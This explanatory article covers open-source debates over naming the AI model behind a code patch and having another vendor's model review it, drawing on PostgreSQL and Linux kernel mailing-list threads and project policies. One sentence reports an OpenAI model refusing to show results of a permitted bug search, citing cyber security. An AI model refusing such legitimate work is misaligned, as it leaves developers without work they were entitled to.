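# Stating which AI model wrote a code patch, and whether review by a different model catches more errors

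## What is being proposed, and what does a reader need to know first?

In software development, AI disclosure is a contributor's statement that an AI system helped write a proposed change to a program. Some projects also want the name of the system and how the contributor set it up. A related proposal is to have an AI system from a different company check the change before anyone accepts it, because a system may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Both ideas matter most in open-source projects, where almost anybody can submit a change and a small group has to decide which changes to keep.

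The two ideas came up together twice in the summer of 2026 on pgsql-hackers, the mailing list where developers of the PostgreSQL database discuss their work. On 22 June, Christophe Pettus announced a guide to the conventions of PostgreSQL's C code. In *Re: The PostgreSQL C Dialect*, Roberto Mello noted its many em dashes and asked whether a large language model (LLM, an AI system that produces text and code) had written it, and if so which one. He did not object to LLMs, but he also asked whether Pettus had used a different model to double-check every statement. Pettus (2026) replied that Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, had expanded his "rather cryptic and uninteresting notes", and that he had checked everything himself rather than using a second model.

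John Naylor, in the same thread, raised two points that the check had missed. He suggested mentioning that PostgreSQL now required C11, a newer version of the C language than the C99 in the guide, and he thought the project now discouraged two type names the guide listed. On 24 June, Pettus removed the warning not to trust the page.

The other exchange began on 25 August, when Robert Haas, one of the developers who can commit changes to PostgreSQL, posted a list of six new features in *scary patch contest*. He had asked Claude which new features of version 19 were the "scariest", judging by the number and type of bugs fixed since the April deadline for new features. One of the six, a command called REPACK, had needed 28 fixes, some for data loss. Jesper Pedersen (2026) suggested asking several LLMs to see if they agreed, because the automatic review tool he mentioned gave very different results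 depending on the LLM loaded. He also pointed out that Haas had not said which LLM he had used "with Claude". Claude is the name of both a family of models and products that run them, and Pedersen wrote that a lot of people still preferred Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Nobody named the model Haas had used in the thread's first nineteen messages.

In both exchanges, a developer asked for the model's name and for another model's opinion in the same short message, though neither exchange concerned an AI-written patch. Pettus's guide is a text, and Haas's list is a review of patches that mostly predate capable AI tools, as Daniel Gustafsson, co-author of one of the six features, pointed out.

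It is hard to tell how good Claude's ranking was. *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (Haas, 2026) reports that the project removed at least two of the six features between 27 August and 15 September. Haas had thought one of those two was relatively low risk, though, and Tom Lane, another developer, had his own reasons to worry about the other, because developers were still discussing repairs to it that would change the database's internal tables. A second model might have produced the same list or a quite different one, but nobody posted a rival ranking in those first nineteen messages.

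### One patch, from prompt to merge

In an invented example, Ana uses an open-source backup program and finds that it cannot restore files whose names contain a line break. She starts a coding agent and asks it to find the cause, fix it, and add a test.

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. Santilli (2026), in *LLM policy*, a message to a mailing list for open-source mapping software, described such systems as programs that take instructions from LLMs and execute them, and said that the humans who start them are responsible for what follows. Ana's agent sends the model her prompt and some source files. The model responds with a request to open another file or run the tests. The agent carries out the request, sends back the result and waits for the next request. The loop ends after some minutes, with three files changed.

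Those changes are the patch. Ana reads them and records them as a commit, a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message. Her message ends like this:

```
Restore files whose names contain a line break

Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz
Assisted-by: Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5
```

The last two lines are trailers, which have a fixed form so that software can read them. In the sign-off, Ana certifies that she has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence, but she promises nothing about its quality. In the Assisted-by line, she discloses the AI's help in roughly the style of the Linux kernel project, which asked contributors to name the model and later moved to drop the request. Some agents add their own trailer. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, recognised the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by a Co-Authored-By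 line that contains the name Claude and an Anthropic email address. That line doesn't include the model version.

To submit her patch on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, Ana opens a pull request, which asks the project to take in her commit. PostgreSQL takes patches by email instead, and its wiki page *Submitting a Patch* advises discussing any non-trivial change on the pgsql-hackers mailing list first, possibly before writing the code. Ana could also have left this step to an AI agent. The one described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) works in the background on a cloud computer, opens the pull request when it finishes, and asks the user for a review.

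An AI reviewer, such as CodeRabbit, may be the first to comment on the pull request, line by line. A human reviewer may read the patch too. A maintainer, who has authority over the project's code, then merges the patch into the program or rejects it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in the popular repositories it covered, agents wrote about 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests. More than 60% of those pull requests had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a patch without commenting.

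Human attention is the scarce resource in reviewing patches. Haas counted 724 commits to the branch for PostgreSQL's coming release between 8 April and 25 September 2025, and 1,169 in the same period of 2026. He attributes the rise mainly to people finding bugs with LLMs. The same tools can draft the repairs, but the drafts are not always correct, so humans still have to review and commit them, and "those humans have not gotten any smarter". Both proposals have practical appeal because a disclosure might help reviewers decide where to look harder, and a second model might do part of the reviewing.

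### Vendor, model, agent and settings

"Ana used Claude" could refer to the vendor, the model or the agent. The vendor is the company that trained the model, in her case Anthropic. The model is the trained system, identified by a name and version, here Claude Opus 5.5. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, describes a model as a set of fixed weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and prompts cannot change. The agent is Claude Code, the program that passes files and commands back and forth.

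Settings are the choices that change the output while the model's name stays the same. One is effort, which governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before returning to the user. In Hallie's illustration, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as much text at high effort as at low. Another is context. With every request, Claude Code sends the system's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a file of project notes, the conversation so far, and any open files.

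Hallie's advice on failures shows why the difference might matter to a reviewer. The advice is to use more effort if the model skipped a file or never ran the tests, and a larger model if it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. A maintainer who knows only that Opus 5.5 wrote a patch cannot tell which weakness to expect.

A single agent can use more than one model on the same patch. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code has a mode called `opusplan` in which an Opus model draws up the plan and a smaller, cheaper Sonnet model carries it out. A trailer with room for only one name has to leave out one of them. The same model can also be available in different agents. In December 2025, GitHub's *Model picker for Copilot coding agent for Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers* (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 among the choices for the Copilot agent,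 and by April 2026 GitHub (2026) offered the same model in a separate Claude agent. Copilot's menu also included an OpenAI model and an "Auto" option that leaves the choice to the product, so the word "Copilot" on a patch doesn't identify even the model's vendor.

Contributors can name the wrong model in good faith. In Claude Code, the short name `opus` refers to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's service but to the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry service. Claude Code also switches to another model automatically when a safety filter flags a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models.

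### Who counts as a different reviewer?

Suppose that Opus 5.5 did write all of Ana's patch. The possible AI reviewers then stand at different distances from the writer:

| Reviewer | Kind of review |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, in the conversation that produced the patch | Same-model review, same session |
| Opus 5.5, in a new session without that conversation | Same-model review, fresh session |
| Sonnet 5.5, also from Anthropic | Same-vendor review by a different model |
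| A model from OpenAI or Google | Cross-vendor review |

Fresh-session review is also a form of same-vendor review. The reviewer has the same weights as the model that wrote the patch, but does not see the conversation or reasoning that led to it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, treats independence of context and independence of model as separate. Song also warns that a model from another developer may not have been trained on different data, and that its errors may still be correlated with the writing model's, meaning that both fail on the same items more often than they would by chance.

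Replacing the reviewer with a model from another vendor also changes the reviewer's ability. If the new model is stronger and finds more errors, its strength may be the only reason, and a stronger model from the first vendor might have done as well.

Published counts do not always sort reviews by model or vendor. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb sort them by product, so their figure for cross-product review does not measure cross-vendor review. They count Gemini Code Assist reviewing a patch by Jules as cross-product review, although Google operates both; 117 of their 45,269 cross-product pull requests are of this kind. They count Copilot reviewing Copilot as same-product review, even though the models behind the two could come from different companies.

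### Measuring a reviewer

Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real defects, and the remaining findings are false alarms.

Suppose a larger patch has exactly ten defects. Opus 5.5, in a fresh session, reports eight problems, of which six are real and two are false alarms. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/8, or 75%. A model from another vendor reports twelve problems, of which six are real, so its recall is also 60% but its precision is only 50%.

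Whether the extra review was worth having depends on which six defects it found. If they are the same six that the first review found, the pair's recall stays at 60% and the project gains only more false alarms. If four are the same and two are new, the pair has found eight of the ten defects, so recall rises to 80%. But someone then has to read sixteen distinct findings, half of them wrong, assuming that no false alarm appears in both lists.

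A model's output varies from run to run, so a second fresh session with Opus 5.5 might also have found two new defects. A fair test compares one review by each of two models with two reviews by the same model.

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many defects there are. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation so that the total would be known. A maintainer with a real patch can measure precision by checking whether each finding is right, but can only guess at the defects that every reviewer missed. Even checking the findings takes knowledge. Claude's ranking had counted two security-related fixes against REPACK, and Antonin Houska, who had worked on the feature, replied that one of them probably repaired an older fault. He could not identify the other.

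### The two claims

Disclosure rests on the claim that the model's name, and perhaps its settings, will be useful to somebody, and developers disagree about this. In a Fedora Linux forum thread, *Bad example? Assisted-by: generic LLM chatbot*, one contributor wanted to know which tools and models a contribution came from and to have "a proper historical record", even if that meant some free advertising in commit messages. In *AI-generated contributions to Qt*, a mailing-list thread about a toolkit for building user interfaces, one participant valued the notice because it alerts reviewers. A reviewer from the KDE desktop project replied that they had never found Assisted-by lines useful except as publicity for a model, and that one can argue for reviewing every patch equally thoroughly. The two were partly discussing different things, since reviewers can be alerted simply by saying that an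 AI took part, while a historical record of models requires names and versions.

Cross-vendor review rests on the claim that a different company's model finds errors that the first vendor's models miss. Zsolt Parragi (2026) made a modest version of this claim on the PostgreSQL list on 28 August. A bug search with Anthropic's Fable had completed about 30% of its planned first round and reported 22 issues, each with a way to reproduce it. Parragi expected another model to find many of the same issues and some different ones. Xuneng Zhou (2026) had meant to try a similar search with Sol, an OpenAI model, but got no findings to compare because the model used up part of the allowance and then refused to show its results, citing cyber security.

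Either claim could be true without the other. Pedersen's advice to ask several models and compare their answers would have worked even if Haas had never named his model. But Mello's question required knowing which model wrote the patch, because otherwise nobody could confirm that the checker was "a different model".

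## What do projects ask contributors to state?

Most popular open-source projects have no written rule about AI. In September 2026, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli searched the 2,000 most-starred active GitHub repositories for rules on contributors' use of AI (*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, 2026). They found rules in 245, about one in eight, though they could have missed rules outside the three kinds of file they searched. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand. Of these, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 13 explicitly leave disclosure optional, and the other 131 give no guidance on it.

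Hora and Robbes (2026) had reported a similar figure in May in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. They found 118 policies in the top 1,000 repositories and counted 60 (51%) as requiring disclosure. Some of those requirements are fairly weak. One of their examples is the policy of Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, but it begins "We encourage disclosure".

In their September study, Hora and colleagues counted 122 disclosure requirements for contributors: 56 for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of the AI's part, nine for the model version, and one for the AI-generated code. They list no requirement for prompts, reasoning effort or other settings.

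One policy can contribute several of these requirements, so the figures don't show exactly how many projects ask only whether AI was used. But nine policies ask for both the agent's name and the extent, so the 122 requirements come from at most 113 policies, and at least 24 of the 137 policies don't specify what a disclosure must contain. For example, ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, requires contributors to "clearly disclose" that they used AI but not to name anything. Maintainers who want to know which version of Claude wrote a patch seldom have a rule that requires contributors to state it.

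Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the rules of 67 prominent projects and found only a few that wanted prompts or a record of the conversation with the AI. They found many of the 67 by following links from one project's policy to another's, so their sample cannot show how common a rule is. They argue that maintainers mainly use disclosure to decide how closely to read a patch. GitHub's Spec Kit project warns that without disclosure, its maintainers cannot easily tell "how much scrutiny to apply". A sentence on what the AI did is probably more useful for that decision than a version number, and a description is also what projects request most.

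Yang and colleagues classify 13 of the 67 projects as preferring to judge all patches by the usual quality standards. One of them is Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line add-ons ("We're not interested in policing tooling"). Hora and Robbes point out that it still wants contributors to mention AI if they used it "meaningfully".

Contributors have to guess what "meaningfully" means, as they do with "significant" or "substantial" in other policies. The Godot game engine project presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. In a June 2026 message to fellow developers of the mapping software PostGIS, Regina Obe, who would never write "Assisted-By: DuckDuckGo" after an ordinary search, wondered whether to disclose a single line of code written with the help of a search engine's AI mode.

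### Trailers, templates and free text

Disclosures usually go in the pull request description (68 of the 105 locations that Hora and colleagues recorded) or the commit message (28). The description stays on the hosting website, while the commit message, with any trailers, is included in every copy of the project's history.

Several foundations have chosen the `Assisted-by` trailer. Since June 2026, OpenSSL (2026), which maintains a widely used encryption library, has required it from anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution. The Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which hosts software for film-making, prescribes the form `Assisted-by: Tool / Model`. In March, the board of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, adopted its *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026). The policy "strongly" recommends the trailer but does not require it, and the trailer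 need only identify the assistant.

PostGIS developers decided that contributors should name the company and the model when an LLM has largely written a contribution. Obe reported that they were torn, because the line naming them felt like marketing and could clutter the commit history if a core developer used AI a lot. Obe said Santilli had suggested that heavy users commit the AI's work under a separate name, such as `strk-ai`, and list the models in that account's profile. That would keep commit messages short, but the profile would change over time, so readers could no longer tell which model wrote an old commit.

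Fedora lets contributors choose whether to name the model, and its examples include both a named model and "generic LLM chatbot". In the discussion *Bad example?*, the participant who had added both examples gave four reasons for allowing the vague version: the tools have no standard names, a name might look like advertising, a name might be sensitive, and Fedora had no use for the information yet. According to another participant, the Kubernetes project bans `Assisted-by` from commit messages because of the marketing, and wants the information in the pull request instead.

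Some agents automatically add a `Co-Authored-By` line, which can name the model. In brewpirate's unofficial copy of Claude Code's settings documentation, the default line credits Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some projects object to listing a program as an author. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks for `Assisted-by` instead and forbids the co-author line. The maintainers of requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove such lines and "take full ownership". Apache Kafka accepts them, so a default line that Kafka allows would break RustPython's rules.

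The Apache Software Foundation was the first to propose `Generated-by`. The OpenInfra Foundation, which oversees the cloud software OpenStack, still accepts that label but now recommends `Assisted-by`, because developers use AI in many ways. If humans substantially rework a patch during review, OpenInfra tells reviewers to consider removing the label, which would leave no record of the AI's first draft in the commit.

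Pull-request templates can ask for more than a trailer holds. The one for any-llm, a project of the company Mozilla.ai, offers three levels of AI use and has blank fields for the model, the developer tool and anything else. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating* (2026) explains that when reviewers know code is fully AI-generated, they can be more candid about it and can tell the contributor to improve the prompt. The template asks for the model and tool names so that people can learn which ones work well with a given codebase. OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, plans to ask for much less. According to InfoQ (2026), contributors will tick a checkbox to confirm that the patch complies with the project's AI policy.

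Free text works best for describing work done partly by a person and partly by AI. A suggestion in ASWF's *2026-03-11 Meeting Notes* (2026) includes a sample answer in which the contributor used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to diagnose a problem, wrote the solution for one class by hand, and then had Claude change two other classes in a similar way. At mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, Rothgang (2025) opened the thread *policy proposal* by asking for disclosure in the pull request, arguing that humans and AI fail in different ways. Another participant's version was "say what you used it for". Rothgang was still revising the draft policy in January 2026.

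The patch that Ana wrote with Claude Code could therefore carry any of these lines:

| Form | Sample line |
|---|---|
| `Assisted-by`, ASWF | `Assisted-by: Claude Code / Claude Opus 5.5` |
| `Assisted-by`, RustPython | `Assisted-by: Claude Code: claude-opus-5-5` |
| `Assisted-by`, PostGIS | `Assisted By: Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5` |
| `Assisted-by`, Fedora's vague version | `Assisted-by: generic LLM chatbot` |
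| `Co-authored-by` | `Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>` |
| `Generated-by` | `Generated-by: Claude Code` |
| Template field, any-llm | `AI Model used: Claude Opus 5.5` |
| Free text, mathlib | "I used Claude to find the cause and write the fix and the test." |

A person can easily read all eight labels, but a program that counts AI-written patches across projects needs a separate rule for each. This is why the analyst firm RedMonk describes the labels as "fragmenting into incompatible conventions".

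### Spinellis's method

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, has proposed a much fuller record. Spinellis, in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, which he last revised in July 2026, describes a set of headers for the end of the commit message. A developer fills them in as follows:

1. Name the tool and the model.
2. Summarise the task in a line.
3. Copy in each prompt, numbered in order. The AI's responses and reasoning can follow each one, but developers will often leave them out.
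4. Give the number of tokens, the small pieces of text in which vendors measure use, by type.
5. Choose one or more roles for the AI from a list of nine, such as design, bug-fixing or code review.

For Ana's patch, the result might be:

```
AI-Tool: Claude Code
AI-Model: Claude Opus 5.5 high
AI-Task: Fix restoring of files with line breaks in their names
AI-Prompt-1: Find out why restore fails on these files, fix it, add a test
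AI-Tokens: input=31000, cached=260000, output=5200
AI-Role: analysis, bug-fixing, code-generation
```

In Spinellis's own example, a developer asks an AI for a small space below the title of a web page, then for a bigger one, and the AI increases it from 10 to 12 pixels. Recording this takes nine headers, including counts of 49,283 input tokens and 426,368 cached tokens (text the service had already processed). Few people would type that by hand for every commit. Spinellis wants bots to add the headers automatically and hopes others will find ways to generate them.

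This format has no header for reasoning effort, so the example puts it after the model's name ("gpt-5.5 medium"). It also has no header for what the human checked. Spinellis allows extra headers and cares more about consistency within each organisation.

Developers who want short commit messages can instead store the headers as a Git note, an annotation that Git keeps beside the commit. Notes are easy to overlook because, according to *git-memento*, Git's log doesn't show them by default and people who copy the repository don't receive them unless they change a setting. Spinellis suggests storing the notes under `ai`. Git AI, a tool that records AI authorship, uses the same location, and Shared Context advises its users to keep other notes elsewhere.

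### Records that software writes

Git AI, now part of OpenAI, automates most of this work. Each time an agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state, marks the new lines as AI-written, and records the agent, model and prompt. It counts lines that change between the agent's runs as human-written. When the developer commits, Git AI gathers the marks into a note that links ranges of lines to the sessions that produced them. It doesn't guess from the style of the code, so it would presumably credit Ana with a fix that she copied by hand from a chatbot in her browser.

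*Agent Trace* (2026), from the maker of the Cursor code editor, is a draft standard for such records. It describes a file in JSON, a structured text format, that labels the contributor of each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can link to the conversation and give an exact model identifier such as `anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, which is more precise than most trailers. The link and the identifier are both optional, so a valid record may show only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50. There are no dedicated fields for effort or human checks, which would have to go in a general field for extra data. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported "early interest" in *Agent Trace*. One tool that uses the format, agentdiff, also signs its records cryptographically.

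GitHub's Copilot agent automatically names Copilot as the author of its commits and the person who started the task as co-author, and since March 2026 the commits have included a link to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). In April, GitHub announced that the agent also signs its commits (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). The signature is evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since.

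A trailer typed by a contributor doesn't guarantee that what it states is true. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* shows how to copy `Assisted-by` lines into the signed record of how a program was built, but calls the trailer "self-asserted". Signing the copy would protect the claim from later changes, but wouldn't make it more likely to be true.

Automatic labels can be false too. On 16 April 2026, a developer of Microsoft's editor VS Code merged a change that made the editor credit Copilot by default on any commit with AI involvement. It's FOSS reported complaints that the line appeared even for people who had turned the AI features off. The editor added the line after they had finished the message, so they could not remove it before committing. A missing label is also weak evidence that no AI was used, because users can switch off the automatic lines in Anthropic's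 Claude Code and, according to a reply in *--trailer in git commit messages can't be stopped*, in Cursor.

### A full record, field by field

Suppose Ana's pull request had three commits: a fix by Opus 5.5, a test by Sonnet 5.5, and a correction she typed herself. Many projects would squash them, meaning the hosting website combines them into one new commit when it merges the patch. According to *Attributing a commit to a different author*, the compiler project LLVM allows no other way to merge a pull request.

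Whether squashing commits preserves the record depends on the record's form. A description or template on the pull request's page is unaffected. GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019) announced that the author of every original commit becomes a co-author of the new one, which preserves Copilot's name where Copilot was an author. GitHub does not do this for an `Assisted-by` line, so somebody may have to copy it across. Even `Co-authored-by` lines can be lost on other platforms, and a GitLab feature request proposes that squashing collect them.

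Notes belong to a particular commit, so a new commit starts without any. Git AI copies them to the new commit, but its *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that several teams had found notes missing or wrong after squashing, and that the developers had fixed those cases by June. agentdiff gives each record its own identifier so that the record doesn't depend on the commit's identifier.

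Even if all the trailers survive, the new commit has two models and a human on it and no indication of who wrote what. Line-by-line records can avoid this, if the software moves them correctly. With trailers alone, Ana's full record would fare like this:

| Field | Ana's entry | Who or what can fill it in | What squashing can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code | Ana, or the agent automatically | Which commits the agent made |
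| Model version | Opus 5.5; Sonnet 5.5 for the test | The agent automatically; Ana if she checked | Which model wrote which commit |
| Reasoning effort | High | Ana, or an agent with a place to record it | Any change of effort between commits |
| Instructions | Two prompts and a file of project notes | Ana, or a session log | Which prompt led to which change |
| Tools | File editor, test runner | A session log | Which version of the code the tests ran on |
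| Part played | Wrote the fix and the test | Ana; software can count lines | Where the AI's work ended and hers began |
| Human checks | Read three files, corrected one | Ana | Which version she read |

The agent is a more reliable source for the model version than Ana, who may have chosen "Auto" or not noticed a switch. Ana can share her instructions as a summary or as the whole conversation. The OpenInfra Foundation asks contributors to explain any prompts or background that reviewers need to understand the change, which Ana could do in two sentences. Git AI links to the full session, but it may be stored on Ana's computer, where maintainers can't open it.

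"Tool" is a confusing word to use on a form because projects use it differently. In Agent Trace and the any-llm template, it means the agent itself. The Linux kernel's original trailer, which Adossi (2026) suggested for another group of projects, lists the agent and model first, followed by optional slots for separate tools.

A model's role in a patch is hard to record automatically because some of its work leaves no lines of code. If a model finds the cause of a bug and a person types the fix, a line count credits only the person. Projects that ask for the model's role tend to offer a few levels. The computer-vision library kornia uses human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and promises not to penalise anyone for choosing wrongly between the last two. shap, a library for explaining models' predictions, instead has Claude classify its own contribution as autonomous, assisted or advised.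 On the kernel mailing list, a message quoted by Christian Brauner put the role in a comment on the trailer, as in `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`.

Software can complete every field except the one for human checks. A session log can show that the tests ran, but not that the contributor understood the code. The any-llm template includes a checkbox that reads "I understand the code I am submitting", and OpenSSL's new licence agreement requires contributors who use AI to declare that they have reviewed and understood the output. Neither document covers how they checked it or whether they used another model to help.

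## Why did the Linux kernel ask for the model's name and then move to drop it?

Few projects want contributors to state which model version they used. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking for this in February 2026 and had deleted the request by November. They argued about it on public mailing lists, where readers can see what they expected to do with the information.

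Contributors send kernel patches by email. Maintainers of subsystems such as networking pass the patches they accept to Linus Torvalds, who merges them into the main version, mainline. A contributor with several related patches introduces them in a separate email called a cover letter, which remains in the mailing-list archive but does not become part of the commit messages. Developers disagreed about both what a disclosure should contain and where it should go.

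### Two proposals in July 2025

On 24 July 2025, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors disclose any automated system that had generated a substantial part of a patch. This would cover LLMs and also older tools such as Coccinelle, which edits C code by pattern. The line would look like this:

```
Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3
```

Gilbert also wanted the prompt in the commit message where possible, so that others could learn what worked. Kees Cook, another developer, asked what automation would ever use such a line. Gilbert replied that people worried about copyright, so AI-written code should be traceable, and that the makers of good tools deserved credit. A rule might get contributors who didn't check AI output carefully to at least acknowledge using it. Projects that ban AI-written code would have trouble if they copied some from the kernel. If one tool tended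 to miss a particular type of check, developers could find the code it had written.

Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that the kernel had long accepted automatically generated code without a label. He added that nobody can learn from a tool's name what prompt or context the contributor gave it. He preferred a sentence in the cover letter. In his sample, the contributor named the model and described heavily editing its output.

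Steven Rostedt wanted AI-written patches to be labeled because he had learned from a news article that a patch he received was written entirely by AI. He wrote that if he had known, he would have examined it a little more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake. A label without the model's name would have been enough for that.

The next day, Levin (2025), in *[RFC 0/2] Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, posted instructions for the AI assistants themselves. They would have to identify themselves as co-developers and give an exact model version. Levin demonstrated this with a patch in which Claude Code changed "dont" to "don't":

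```
Co-developed-by: Claude claude-opus-4-20250514
```

Mauro Carvalho Chehab pointed out that any spellchecker could have done the same. Jakub Kicinski wanted the line in the part of the email that Git discards when a maintainer applies the patch, because after that point it was "just free advertising". Rostedt asked how this differed from developers using corporate email addresses. He adds "(Google)" to his own sign-off to show who pays him.

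Rostedt also explained how a model's name could help after a patch was merged. If a pattern of bugs appeared only in patches that several developers had written with the same agent, the agent would be the likely cause. Searching for its name would then find other code to check. Cook had seen no benefit in a trailer the day before, but he thought this might be the best use of the information. He had once searched for all the commits by a set of authors for security audits, and didn't want to have to go through the mail archive to do the same for an agent.

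Dan Williams doubted that a short trailer could hold all the information needed for such an investigation, because prompts and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) also affect what a model writes. Kicinski thought the information had "no proven use right now". He noted that kernel developers had never needed to record exact versions of their older code-checking tools.

Levin's choice of label was abandoned during the discussion. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, David Hildenbrand suggested `Assisted-by` instead, as Ryabitsev had.

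### The rule in Linux 7.0

In December 2025, Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, submitted a new document based on a consensus at that year's Maintainers Summit, a meeting of leading kernel developers. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows that Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, and it came out with Linux 7.0. In that version, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked for a trailer in this form:

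```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The last two slots were optional and were for specialised analysis tools such as sparse, which checks C code for mistakes. The sample line was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. Contributors were not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors. The line had no slot for prompts or for the AI's role.

The only reason the document gave was that attribution "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". It left out the more specific reasons Gilbert and Rostedt had offered, so a contributor who read it could not tell what the model's name would be used for.

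At first, contributors who followed the rule got an error message from checkpatch, the kernel's script for checking patches. Bart Van Assche reported the problem on 10 March. The script didn't recognise the new trailer's label and expected an email address after it. On 11 March, Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, proposed a fix that would accept the trailer and warn contributors if they left out the agent or model.

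Levin's check looked only for a colon with text on both sides, so `Assisted-by: x:y` would pass and `Assisted-by: LLM` would not. Later that month, Harry Wentland (2026) proposed similar support in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, was in favour, since "we *do* want people using that tag" ("tag" is kernel developers' word for a trailer).

### Brauner's objection and two recollections

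Jori Koolstra read the document and named the model in some clean-up commits. Koolstra says this triggered the argument that led to the rule's revision.

On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the agent and model names with "LLM". He was irritated that the project's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies and their proprietary products. He also could not see what the project got in return, and asked whether somebody planned to publish statistics on the most popular model. With the shorter label, reviewers would still know to be careful. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule at all, because he thought most people outside the core group ignored it.

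Two developers replied within ten minutes and remembered the purpose differently. Mark Brown recalled that the names were meant to help developers assess patches, but he wasn't sure that the differences they were seeing came from the tools rather than the skill of the people using them.

Corbet recalled two other reasons for recording the model's name. The project could identify the commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against a particular LLM, or if a model proved to have "an inclination toward specific types of security issues". Gilbert had offered versions of both reasons a year earlier. Corbet would not guess whether either would ever prove useful, and neither concerned choosing a different model to review the patch.

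Rostedt's argument from 2025 partly answers Brown's doubt. If the same fault appears in many people's patches, but only when they use one model, a single careless operator is unlikely to be the cause. But that comparison requires enough trailers that name the model. Only about 5% of commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2 had an `Assisted-by` trailer. Corbet asked what people thought the real rate of AI use was. If it was several times higher, a search for one model's commits would miss most of them. He argued that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful" and wanted the project to enforce the rule or drop it.

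### The signal without the name

On 2 July, Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove the requirement. He complained that not everyone followed the rule, that the trailers advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear why the kernel project was collecting the data.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains several of the kernel's subsystems, opposed the removal. He replied to the complaint about advertising, "Who cares, make up a name". He wanted to know when a contributor had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected someone had left out the trailer, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". The trailer was already useful for many patches in his subsystems.

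When Laurent Pinchart asked whether "LLM" would be enough in the trailer, Kroah-Hartman answered on 3 July that he didn't care what the trailer said as long as it stayed. He saw no harm in leaving the format as it was, since some people might want to show off their model and some companies refused to let the name appear.

Pinchart also used disclosures to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. For that, he needed only a readable statement when the patch arrived, not a trailer. Another participant thought a cover letter would give everyone what they wanted, with more room to explain how the contributor had used the LLM. The reply was that a standard trailer was "much much clearer and easier". Layton said he had no strong preference about keeping the trailer, but wanted to understand its intended uses if it stayed.

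Others found practical problems with the rule. Theodore Ts'o thought requiring a model name was a bad idea because some developers might be using unreleased products whose names they had to keep secret. Vlastimil Babka considered the rule impossible to enforce, since a contributor who left out the trailer could deny having used AI. This objection applies to both the short form and the long one. Brauner suggested abolishing the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem ask for what it needed. Someone replied that the kernel should have either one very simple rule for everybody or no such trailers.

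Shortening the trailer was an easy compromise because Kroah-Hartman, its firmest defender in July, did not use the part being removed. That part would have helped with the two investigations that Corbet had described, but those were hypothetical.

On 22 July, Corbet reposted Brauner's change with a shorter explanation (Corbet, 2026, *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). He was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy, and he wanted to be sure of a consensus. He asked whether the Technical Advisory Board, the group of kernel developers the document had come from, agreed with the change. He also said that at least one maintainer was deleting `Assisted-by` trailers from patches before applying them, and asked whether the new wording would be enough to stop that. Layton, Koolstra and Lorenzo Stoakes had already approved Brauner's version, and Hildenbrand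 and Chehab now approved Corbet's.

Ryabitsev answered with an idea he had been trying out in one of his own projects. He had taught his agent to add a few words on what it had done:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

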